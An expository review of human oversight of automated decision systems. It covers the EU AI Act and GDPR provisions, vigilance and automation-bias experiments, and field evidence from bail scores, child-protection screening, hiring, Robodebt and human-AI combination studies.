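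The split between provider and deployer creates a second problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls reviewers' workload and fatigue, which also affect automation bias. Only the article on providers mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the two articles together, so that the deployer's duty to provide training and support covers the causes of bias it controls. This seems sensible, because a well-designed warning will do little to help a caseworker who has 30 seconds per file.

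Proving a breach would also be difficult. One bad approval rarely shows automation bias, since a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of review. An expert could, for instance, check timestamps and what the reviewers had been told about the bias.

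In some fields, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a hiring tool's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's limit. A reviewer who approves the list may have deferred to the tool, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate in a group of 20 means little. EU discrimination law does not necessarily use the provider's threshold. The reviewer's miss rate therefore depends on which definition of an error applies.

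Because the Act names only over-reliance, providers may also have an incentive to encourage reviewers to reject too many outputs. Wrong rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected, so the content of the technical standards under the Act matters. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require that expense for every high-risk system.

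### Dates and exceptions

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that date, legislators postponed it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. They left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
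| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems in use before those dates, with no significant design change since | No date |
| The same older systems, if meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

A welfare office that introduces an AI tool in 2026 could use it for nearly four years before Article 14 applies. A private employer that starts using a hiring tool now may never have to comply unless the tool's design changes significantly. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. It softened a separate duty on AI training. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

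A provider can also keep a system out of the high-risk category by citing human review. Under Article 6(3), a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. One condition covers tools that check an earlier human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to a tool that is only meant to support them, and that Article 14's warning about this applies only to high-risk systems. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which limits the problem.

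Complying with the AI Act does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Even if a lender trains its loan officers thoroughly and warns them about automation bias, its decisions could still count as automated under the SCHUFA test if the officers' refusals in practice follow the score.

Article 14 is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that having a person approve every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose that a person set rules and limits in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, and they consider this arguably compatible with Article 14.

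### The different jobs a person can do

So far the reviewer has mostly been someone who catches errors, but lawmakers have other reasons for requiring a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several roles:

- *Corrective*: fixing errors, adapting a general rule to an unusual case, or countering bias.
- *Resilience*: taking over or shutting the system down when it fails.
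- *Justificatory*: giving reasons for the decision.
- *Dignitary*: ensuring that a human being deals with the person affected.
- *Accountability*: bearing responsibility for the outcome.

People can also slow a process down or help users deal with the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about correcting errors and making systems resilient, as its mention of a stop button suggests. The rights to human intervention and to give one's side under Article 22 of the GDPR also protect people's dignity, even when the original decision was right.

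Someone who suits one role may not suit another. A benefits officer who meets a claimant, listens and clearly explains a refusal fills the dignitary and justificatory roles well. The same officer may never notice that the software underpays disabled claimants by 5%, because the error shows up only across thousands of files. A statistician could find the pattern but would not comfort the claimant. The roles can also conflict, since an officer who spends all day justifying the software's refusals gets little practice at questioning them.

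Accountability is a bigger problem. The head of the agency chose the software and can replace it but doesn't see individual files, while the officer sees the files but can't change the software. If the law only requires a human "in the loop", the agency will probably pick the officer, who is then the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues therefore urge policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, rather than add a person and assume the combination will have the strengths of both.

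### Green's charge of false security

Green cites experiments and field studies of reviewers to argue that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies assign to them. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making officials and the public comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, so it required written warnings alongside the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can be useful only if it changes some sentences. He also argues that if the court did not trust COMPAS without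 a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for trusting it with that oversight.

He makes a similar objection to guidance that doesn't count people as reviewers if they nearly always agree with the system. Such guidance pushes reviewers to disagree regularly. But a system that needs frequent correction should be repaired or withdrawn, and overruling an accurate system more often would mostly add errors.

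Green argues that human oversight also shifts blame. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done much better, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

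Supporters of these laws can reply that a legal duty gives affected people something to enforce. The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused someone a loan, and it ended with a wider reading of Article 22. Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts were automated decisions because the employees who reviewed the cases had little more than a symbolic role. The drivers could not have argued that the review was a sham without the word "solely" in the law.

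The reply is weaker for the AI Act. Someone harmed by a high-risk system can complain to the supervising authority, which can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 14 does not give that person a right to a human reviewer. Even under the GDPR, as Green points out, people have to request a human reviewer themselves after a decision has already affected them, and many lack the knowledge or money to do so.

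Both sides can be right. A refused applicant benefits from a right to a hearing before someone who can change the decision, even if that person would not have caught the error unprompted. A regulator who approves a flawed system because a human will review it is relying on the reviewer as a safety barrier, so it matters how often the reviewer misses errors. Green would still allow human review, but he would require agencies to produce evidence that it works before they adopt the algorithm.

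## Why people miss the errors of systems they supervise

Green wants agencies to prove that human review works because he thinks it usually doesn't. Psychologists have been gathering relevant evidence since the Second World War, when British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The airmen were highly trained and motivated, but they missed more of the blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

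### Half an hour at the clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler task. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a 6-inch pointer that moved the same distance around a blank white face every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. About 1 movement in 100 was a signal.

People watching for signals become less accurate over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Across many later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories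 that used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Mackworth also told some participants that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals. This warning made no difference. A telephone message urging participants to try harder sharply improved performance, but *The vigilance decrement* attributes this to the interruption, since other appeals for attention had no effect.

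Researchers still disagree about what changes as vigilance declines. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, they may want more evidence before reporting a signal, or their attention may lapse completely for a few moments. McCarley and Yamani found signs of all three in 2021. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that later studies using the same method confirmed only the demand for more evidence and the lapses. A lapse does more damage when a pharmacist is monitoring running infusion pumps than when each dose waits for the pharmacist's signature.

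### Rare errors and a higher bar

When errors are rare, a reviewer is less likely to notice each one, even when the reviewer is fresh. Signal detection theory explains this by distinguishing between sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they object.

Suppose we could score how suspicious each dose looks to a pharmacist. Correct doses average 0 and wrong ones average 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The overlap is small, so this pharmacist is good at the job. To make as few mistakes as possible, the pharmacist should object whenever a dose is more likely wrong than right. If half of all doses are wrong, the bar sits midway between the averages, at 1.5. If a share p of doses is wrong, the bar is

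1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3

The second term grows as errors become rarer, because a dose that looks slightly odd is then more likely to be correct.

| Share of doses that are wrong | Suspicion needed to object | Wrong doses missed | Correct doses queried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.80 | 79% | 0.007% |

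The pharmacist's sensitivity is identical in every row. Only the expectation of error changes, and the miss rate goes from 7% to 79%.

*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effect. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six disks and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people caught a higher share of them and also raised more false alarms, as the model predicts if people need less evidence to report one.

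The rarity of signals may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. In a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, Craig found that people start a session expecting more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer signals and so miss more of the real ones.

Improving a system can make its reviewer worse at catching errors, which complicates safety analysis. Suppose the dose tool handles 100,000 doses and gets 1 in 100 wrong. In the model, the pharmacist misses 513 of the 1,000 errors. The maker then improves the tool so that it gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong. An analyst who reuses the old miss rate will expect the pharmacist to miss 51 of the remaining 100 errors, but in the model the pharmacist misses 79. The upgrade is still worthwhile because it cuts missed errors from 513 to 79, but a hazard log that keeps the old miss rate will overstate the share of errors the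 pharmacist catches.

The model treats a missed overdose and a needless query as equally bad, but hospitals consider a missed overdose worse. If it is 100 times worse, then at 1 error in 1,000 the bar should drop to about 2.27. The pharmacist would then miss 23% of errors and query nearly 1,200 of 99,900 good doses. A hospital that wants the lower bar has to accept those queries, and a pharmacist who hears complaints about every delay will be tempted to raise it.

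### A steady machine and a busy person

In the clock test, people had to find the signals themselves. A human reviewer often supervises a machine that already looks for them. This can lead to automation complacency, in which people poorly monitor a system that rarely fails.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the experiment that established that people miss the errors of systems they supervise. Forty people each flew a PC-based flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

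After about 20 minutes, participants supervising an automated routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those supervising a routine whose reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as quality. A person who has seen a routine behave the same way for 20 minutes has little reason to check it again.

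The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's pattern. This doesn't contradict Mackworth, whose watches lasted up to two hours and whose signals were brief, but it suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their limited attention. Steering needed constant correction, while the monitored system usually needed none. The word "complacency" suggests laziness, which fits these results badly.

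*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Silence and wrong advice

Many systems also give the reviewer instructions, and automation bias then leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

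Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of both in 1999. According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

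The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for those without it, so an airline might reasonably choose the aid. But an analyst who counts the person as a safety barrier cares only about the moments when the machine fails, and in those moments the miss rate was 41% or 65% with the aid, compared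 with 3% without it.

When asked, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A person may follow bad advice because they never look at the gauge, because they look but explain away the reading, or because they look without taking it in. In the last case, they will honestly report having checked.

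Another of Skitka's experiments compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs working as pilot and co-pilot, both responsible for monitoring. The pairs did not do significantly better. Across all conditions, the crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss about 10%. The co-pilots may have been too busy to help, because they also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A parallel NASA study of two-pilot crews also found automation bias.

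### The ironies of automation

In the cases so far, the reviewer knew how to do the task but didn't notice that it needed doing. A reviewer who does notice may still lack the skill to do it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make the work left to humans harder while removing their means of learning it.

Designers automate a task because they consider the operator slow or unreliable. They automate the parts they understand and leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be unusual and difficult. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system, which the company installed because it does the job better than a person. The company therefore expects a person to judge whether the system is doing the job properly, even though it chose the system for outperforming people.

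Operators lose skill when they no longer do the work. Someone who controls a chemical process by hand learns how it reacts and makes small, well-timed corrections. After a few years of watching a computer do it, the same person may overcorrect and then wait to see what happens. They also know less about the plant's current state than if they had been running it all morning. And they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

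Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still draw on skills they learned under manual control, but their successors never worked that way. People monitor poorly after half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She ends with the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

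A pharmacist who once calculated hundreds of children's doses by hand now approves the dose tool's suggestions. Five years later the tool suggests a strange dose for a premature baby with failing kidneys. This dose is among the hardest in the hospital to calculate, and the pharmacist has had almost no recent practice with even the easier ones.

Bainbridge offered an argument, not experimental evidence. The argument applies strongly to a reviewer who has stopped doing the underlying work, and less strongly to a doctor who still examines patients all day and consults a program about a few of them.

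### Causes that lie in the job

An organisation can also give a capable, alert reviewer a task that nobody could do. Gaube and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. They draw on earlier research and do not test these conditions, but simple arithmetic shows how the lack of either could raise the miss rate.

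Supervisors may not have time to check everything they approve. Suppose a pharmacist has to approve 400 doses in an eight-hour shift, which allows 72 seconds each. If a full independent check takes three minutes, the pharmacist can check at most 160 doses, or 40%. Unless something flags the suspicious doses, the pharmacist will miss about 60% of the errors, even if every check is perfect.

*Independent information.* Skitka's students had accurate gauges and could have caught every error. A pharmacist who has only the mistyped weight in the record has nothing accurate to check the dose against. In the signal-detection example, these wrong doses have the same average suspicion score as the correct ones, so the pharmacist will query the same share of both wherever they set the bar. More effort helps only if it leads the pharmacist to look outside the record.

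A reviewer who can only report errors to a manager has to notice an error and then persuade the manager to act. If the reviewer notices 80% of errors and the manager accepts half of the objections, together they stop 40% of errors. A test of the reviewer's judgement alone would still give a score of 80%.

People may also miss errors because objecting is more trouble than approving. An objection may mean extra forms, an angry colleague or a missed target, while a wrong approval often has no visible consequence for months. In the example with 1 wrong dose in 100, the pharmacist missed 51% of the errors when a needless query and a missed error mattered equally to them. If a needless query matters ten times as much, the pharmacist needs stronger evidence before objecting, almost exactly as if errors were ten times rarer, and misses 79%. The pharmacist may not be aware of this.

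### What training changes

Training has helped most against commission errors. In Skitka's crew experiment, some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Neither the order to verify alone nor the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction made a significant difference.

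Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no form of training reduced omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives the reviewer something to check at a particular moment, while noticing a problem the system has missed requires checking all the time. The 2010 review went further and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means eliminate, but it does not mean that training achieves nothing.

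Several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who trained with frequent signals detected more of them later, even when signals had become rare. This fits the idea that people have an expectation about how often they should object. Long practice can also make a simple detection almost automatic. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised over several hundred trials showed no decline on the task that had become automatic, while performance did decline on tasks that still needed deliberate effort. Errors in a benefits decision or a child's dose vary far more than the signals in such an experiment, so detection can probably become automatic only for reviewers who look for one fixed pattern.

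Much of what slows the decline in vigilance lies outside training, and *The vigilance decrement* lists interruptions, stimulants and feedback on performance. Feedback is scarce in review work, since a pharmacist who misses an overdose may never learn of it. Training also cannot give the pharmacist a second measurement of the child's weight or two more minutes per dose.

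## Evidence from courts, welfare offices and child protection

Officials who use risk scores rarely have a gauge that shows the right answer, as Skitka's students did. A risk score is a number, usually calculated by software from a person's record, that estimates how likely the person is to do something, such as miss a court date. An official can overrule the score, but may not learn whether it was wrong until months later, if ever.

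### Overruling a bail score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people could improve on a risk score for this decision. They trained a model on data from 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released. Of these defendants, 29.8% were rearrested before trial or failed to appear. The model used the defendant's age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear. It was about as accurate as the scores American courts use.

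In June 2018 the researchers recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person estimated the risk that each of 25 defendants would break the terms of release. Everyone saw the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, and 304 people also saw the model's estimate. Participants earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)² points for each estimate, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. For an estimate of 20%, they earned 0.96 points if the defendant complied and 0.36 if not.

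| Who made the estimate | Average points | Rated high-risk among defendants who behaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score improved people's estimates, but they would have done better still by using it unchanged. They departed from it 59% of the time, and only 24% of them did better than the score over their 25 cases.

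Each participant saw a different set of defendants, so the score performed well for some participants and badly for others. Participants' ratings of its accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy. This was a hard test, since nobody told them how the cases turned out.

Green and Chen addressed that objection in the second experiment of *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, run in March 2019. In it, 1,156 participants assessed bail cases and another 732 assessed loan applications, with 40 cases per participant. Some saw only the case, and others also saw the score. Each remaining group saw the score with one change: it was already filled in as their answer, it came with an explanation, it appeared only after they had made their own estimate, or they learned the true outcome after each answer.

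No group could reliably judge the score's accuracy, including the group that learned the outcomes. That group earned 0.751 points on the bail task, about the same as people without a score (0.750). Many of its members began answering 0% or 100% after seeing whether a defendant broke the terms of release. People who made their own estimate first and then revised it did best of the groups, with 0.782 points compared with 0.774 for those who simply saw the score, but the score alone earned 0.803.

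These differences are small. In the bail sample, 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of release, so someone who answered "30%" for everyone would have earned about 0.78. Most groups did worse than that, and the risk score did only slightly better. The task was hard, and participants had no relevant information beyond what the score already used.

Their changes also affected black and white defendants differently. In the first experiment, people raised the score's estimate for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Race did not significantly predict these changes once the researchers accounted for other facts about the defendants. People were reacting to features such as earlier arrests, which were more common among the black defendants and which the score had already counted. In the second experiment, when the score was higher than people's usual estimate, those who were simply shown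 it gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. This gap fell from 0.38 to 0.07 when people made their own estimate before seeing the score.

### Judges with a score in front of them

The participants were paid a few dollars and never met a defendant, so judges might do better. Records from real courts are not encouraging, though they are harder to interpret.

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision since 2011. According to an evaluation cited by Green and Chen, the score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Judges in Virginia also often overruled recommendations to release people and relied on the score less over time.

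Such figures show that judges did not defer blindly, but not how often they were wrong. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so a needless detention looks the same as a necessary one in the data.

Studies disagree about how the score affected racial disparities in Kentucky. The evaluation found that it left them unchanged. A 2019 working paper by Alex Albright found that the gap between black and white defendants had grown, according to the summary in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely, and judges overruled low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black.

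*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimated how often Virginia's pretrial risk score and judges made errors. Among defendants equally likely to break the terms of release, the score recommended detention more often for black defendants. The judges, whose review is supposed to catch such bias, added to it. They were more likely to detain black defendants whatever the score recommended, and their error rates differed by race even more than the score's.

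Judges did somewhat better in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. The study, also summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### The faulty score in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's errors also comes from an accident, with the tool that helps hotline workers in Allegheny County choose which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the county will later take a child from the home or receive another report. If the removal part of the score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval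 to close it.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some workers scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The researchers excluded cases in which workers had no choice, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

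Workers appear to have paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose recalculated score warranted a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after.

Workers still went against wrong scores more often than right ones. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had a mandatory flag whatever score the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

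The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. In the 11–15 group, officials offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory by mistake, modestly fewer than the 66% they investigated among all cases marked as mandatory. Some investigations of wrongly flagged families may have been justified, since a correct score of 16 is still high.

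The study cannot show that workers noticed anything wrong with the score. Suppose a worker always gives equal weight to the score and the call. When the score is too low but the call sounds alarming, the worker investigates without suspecting a fault. This would protect children just as well as noticing the error, but it would also mean that workers partly discount correct scores. On balance, the tool still seems to have helped workers. The county opened a new case for 18% of the families it investigated before it adopted the tool, and for 21% afterwards.

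The study was retrospective, so the researchers could not vary the workers' conditions, but they suggest several that probably helped. Workers heard the call itself and could look up the family's records directly. When the tool's queries wrongly returned a zero for a parent's history, the data system still held the true entry, so in safety terms the worker was partly independent of the fault. Workers also had time to look and authority to disagree, although they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case.

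The workers had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. People hired later might not. The tool showed only a number, without the inputs behind it. Listing the inputs might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts as the model, and the only additional information they had was race and gender. Any error in those five facts would therefore have been in their information too.

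### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would stop discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

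The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third received recommendations from a fair AI, and a third from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

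The professionals did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both equally often. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation.

This weak influence still changed who was selected. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, men had the advantage. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. A warning alone therefore did not protect applicants, which is relevant to the AI Act's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias.

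The professionals' own preferences affected their decisions equally in all three groups, so the AI made them neither more nor less likely to act on their prejudices. The bias in the AI's recommendations added to their own. An employer who buys a fair AI therefore still has to deal with the biases of the people using it.

In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. They also said they rarely learn whether a decision was right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that individual reviewers are not enough to prevent discrimination, and called for continuous monitoring of outcomes. Gaudeul and colleagues also raise the possibility of reviewing the overrulings for bias.

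The experiment was limited because the professionals saw only the applicant characteristics that the models used, and could not call references or meet candidates. Several said in the interviews that their value lay in judging an individual's situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do.

### Robodebt, a system without the reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes the reviewer. The country's welfare agency, Centrelink, compares the income that claimants report each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff used to investigate mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records. From 2016, software handled most of this work. It asked the claimant to explain the mismatch. If the claimant did not supply payslips, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

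Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The software spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. It therefore calculates that she had A$13,000 of unreported income while on benefits and issues a demand for repayment. Her reports and the tax record are both accurate, but averaging gives wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies.

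In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

A single set of payslips would have shown that the woman's debt was false, so even a mediocre reviewer who obtained payslips would probably have stopped many such demands. A caseworker who saw only the averaged figure would have had no reason to object. Robodebt removed both the human reviewer and the independent information, and left claimants to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Checking cases by hand also limits how many mistakes an agency can make in a week, even if staff catch none of them.

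Robodebt doesn't prove that any reviewer is better than none. Its method was wrong in a way that a basic check would reveal, whereas Green and Chen's participants made a fairly good score worse.

### When overruling helps

In a yes-or-no decision, overruling the system corrects the result only if the system was wrong. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and an official overrules it in 100 cases chosen at random. The official would fix about 10 errors and create about 90. To fix more errors than they create, the official has to overrule the system in cases where it is wrong more than half the time, which is over five times its usual error rate.

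People can hardly correct a score's errors if they have only the information used to calculate it. They may weigh the same facts better than a badly built model, but Green and Chen's participants weighed them worse than the model did. The hotline workers could correct errors because the call and the family's records gave them information that the faulty queries had lost.

The bar is lower when a missed error is much worse than a needless objection, as with the pharmacist's overdoses. Failing to investigate when a child is in danger is worse than making a needless visit, which may be one reason the hotline workers corrected low scores much more readily than high ones.

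A low bar for overruling a score can also lead to unfairness, because officials may apply it to some groups and not others. Kentucky's judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for black defendants, while in Allegheny County researchers found no sign that hotline workers' responses to the tool worsened racial disparities. The hotline workers had specific information about each family, whereas a judge in a brief bail hearing may have little more than an impression of the defendant and the charge and record, which the score has probably already counted.

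## Evidence from medicine, insurance and AI agents

The hotline workers could correct a faulty score because they had heard the call themselves. Experiments on other kinds of work also suggest that overruling helps when the person knows enough to tell where the system is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

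### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was stronger (g = −0.23).

The average hides a split. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same design on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each:

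| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding a person to the AI cut errors from 27 to 10 per 100 on the bird task, but raised them from 27 to 31 on the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than a coin toss. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to automate the tasks that machines already do better than people.

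In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also the arrangement most oversight laws are written for. Explaining the AI's advice or showing its confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than people or AI alone, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

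The results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. The scores also measure overall performance, whereas a safety analyst may care far more about one type of error. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat "synergy", in which a person and an AI together outperform either alone, as a harder goal than catching errors.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

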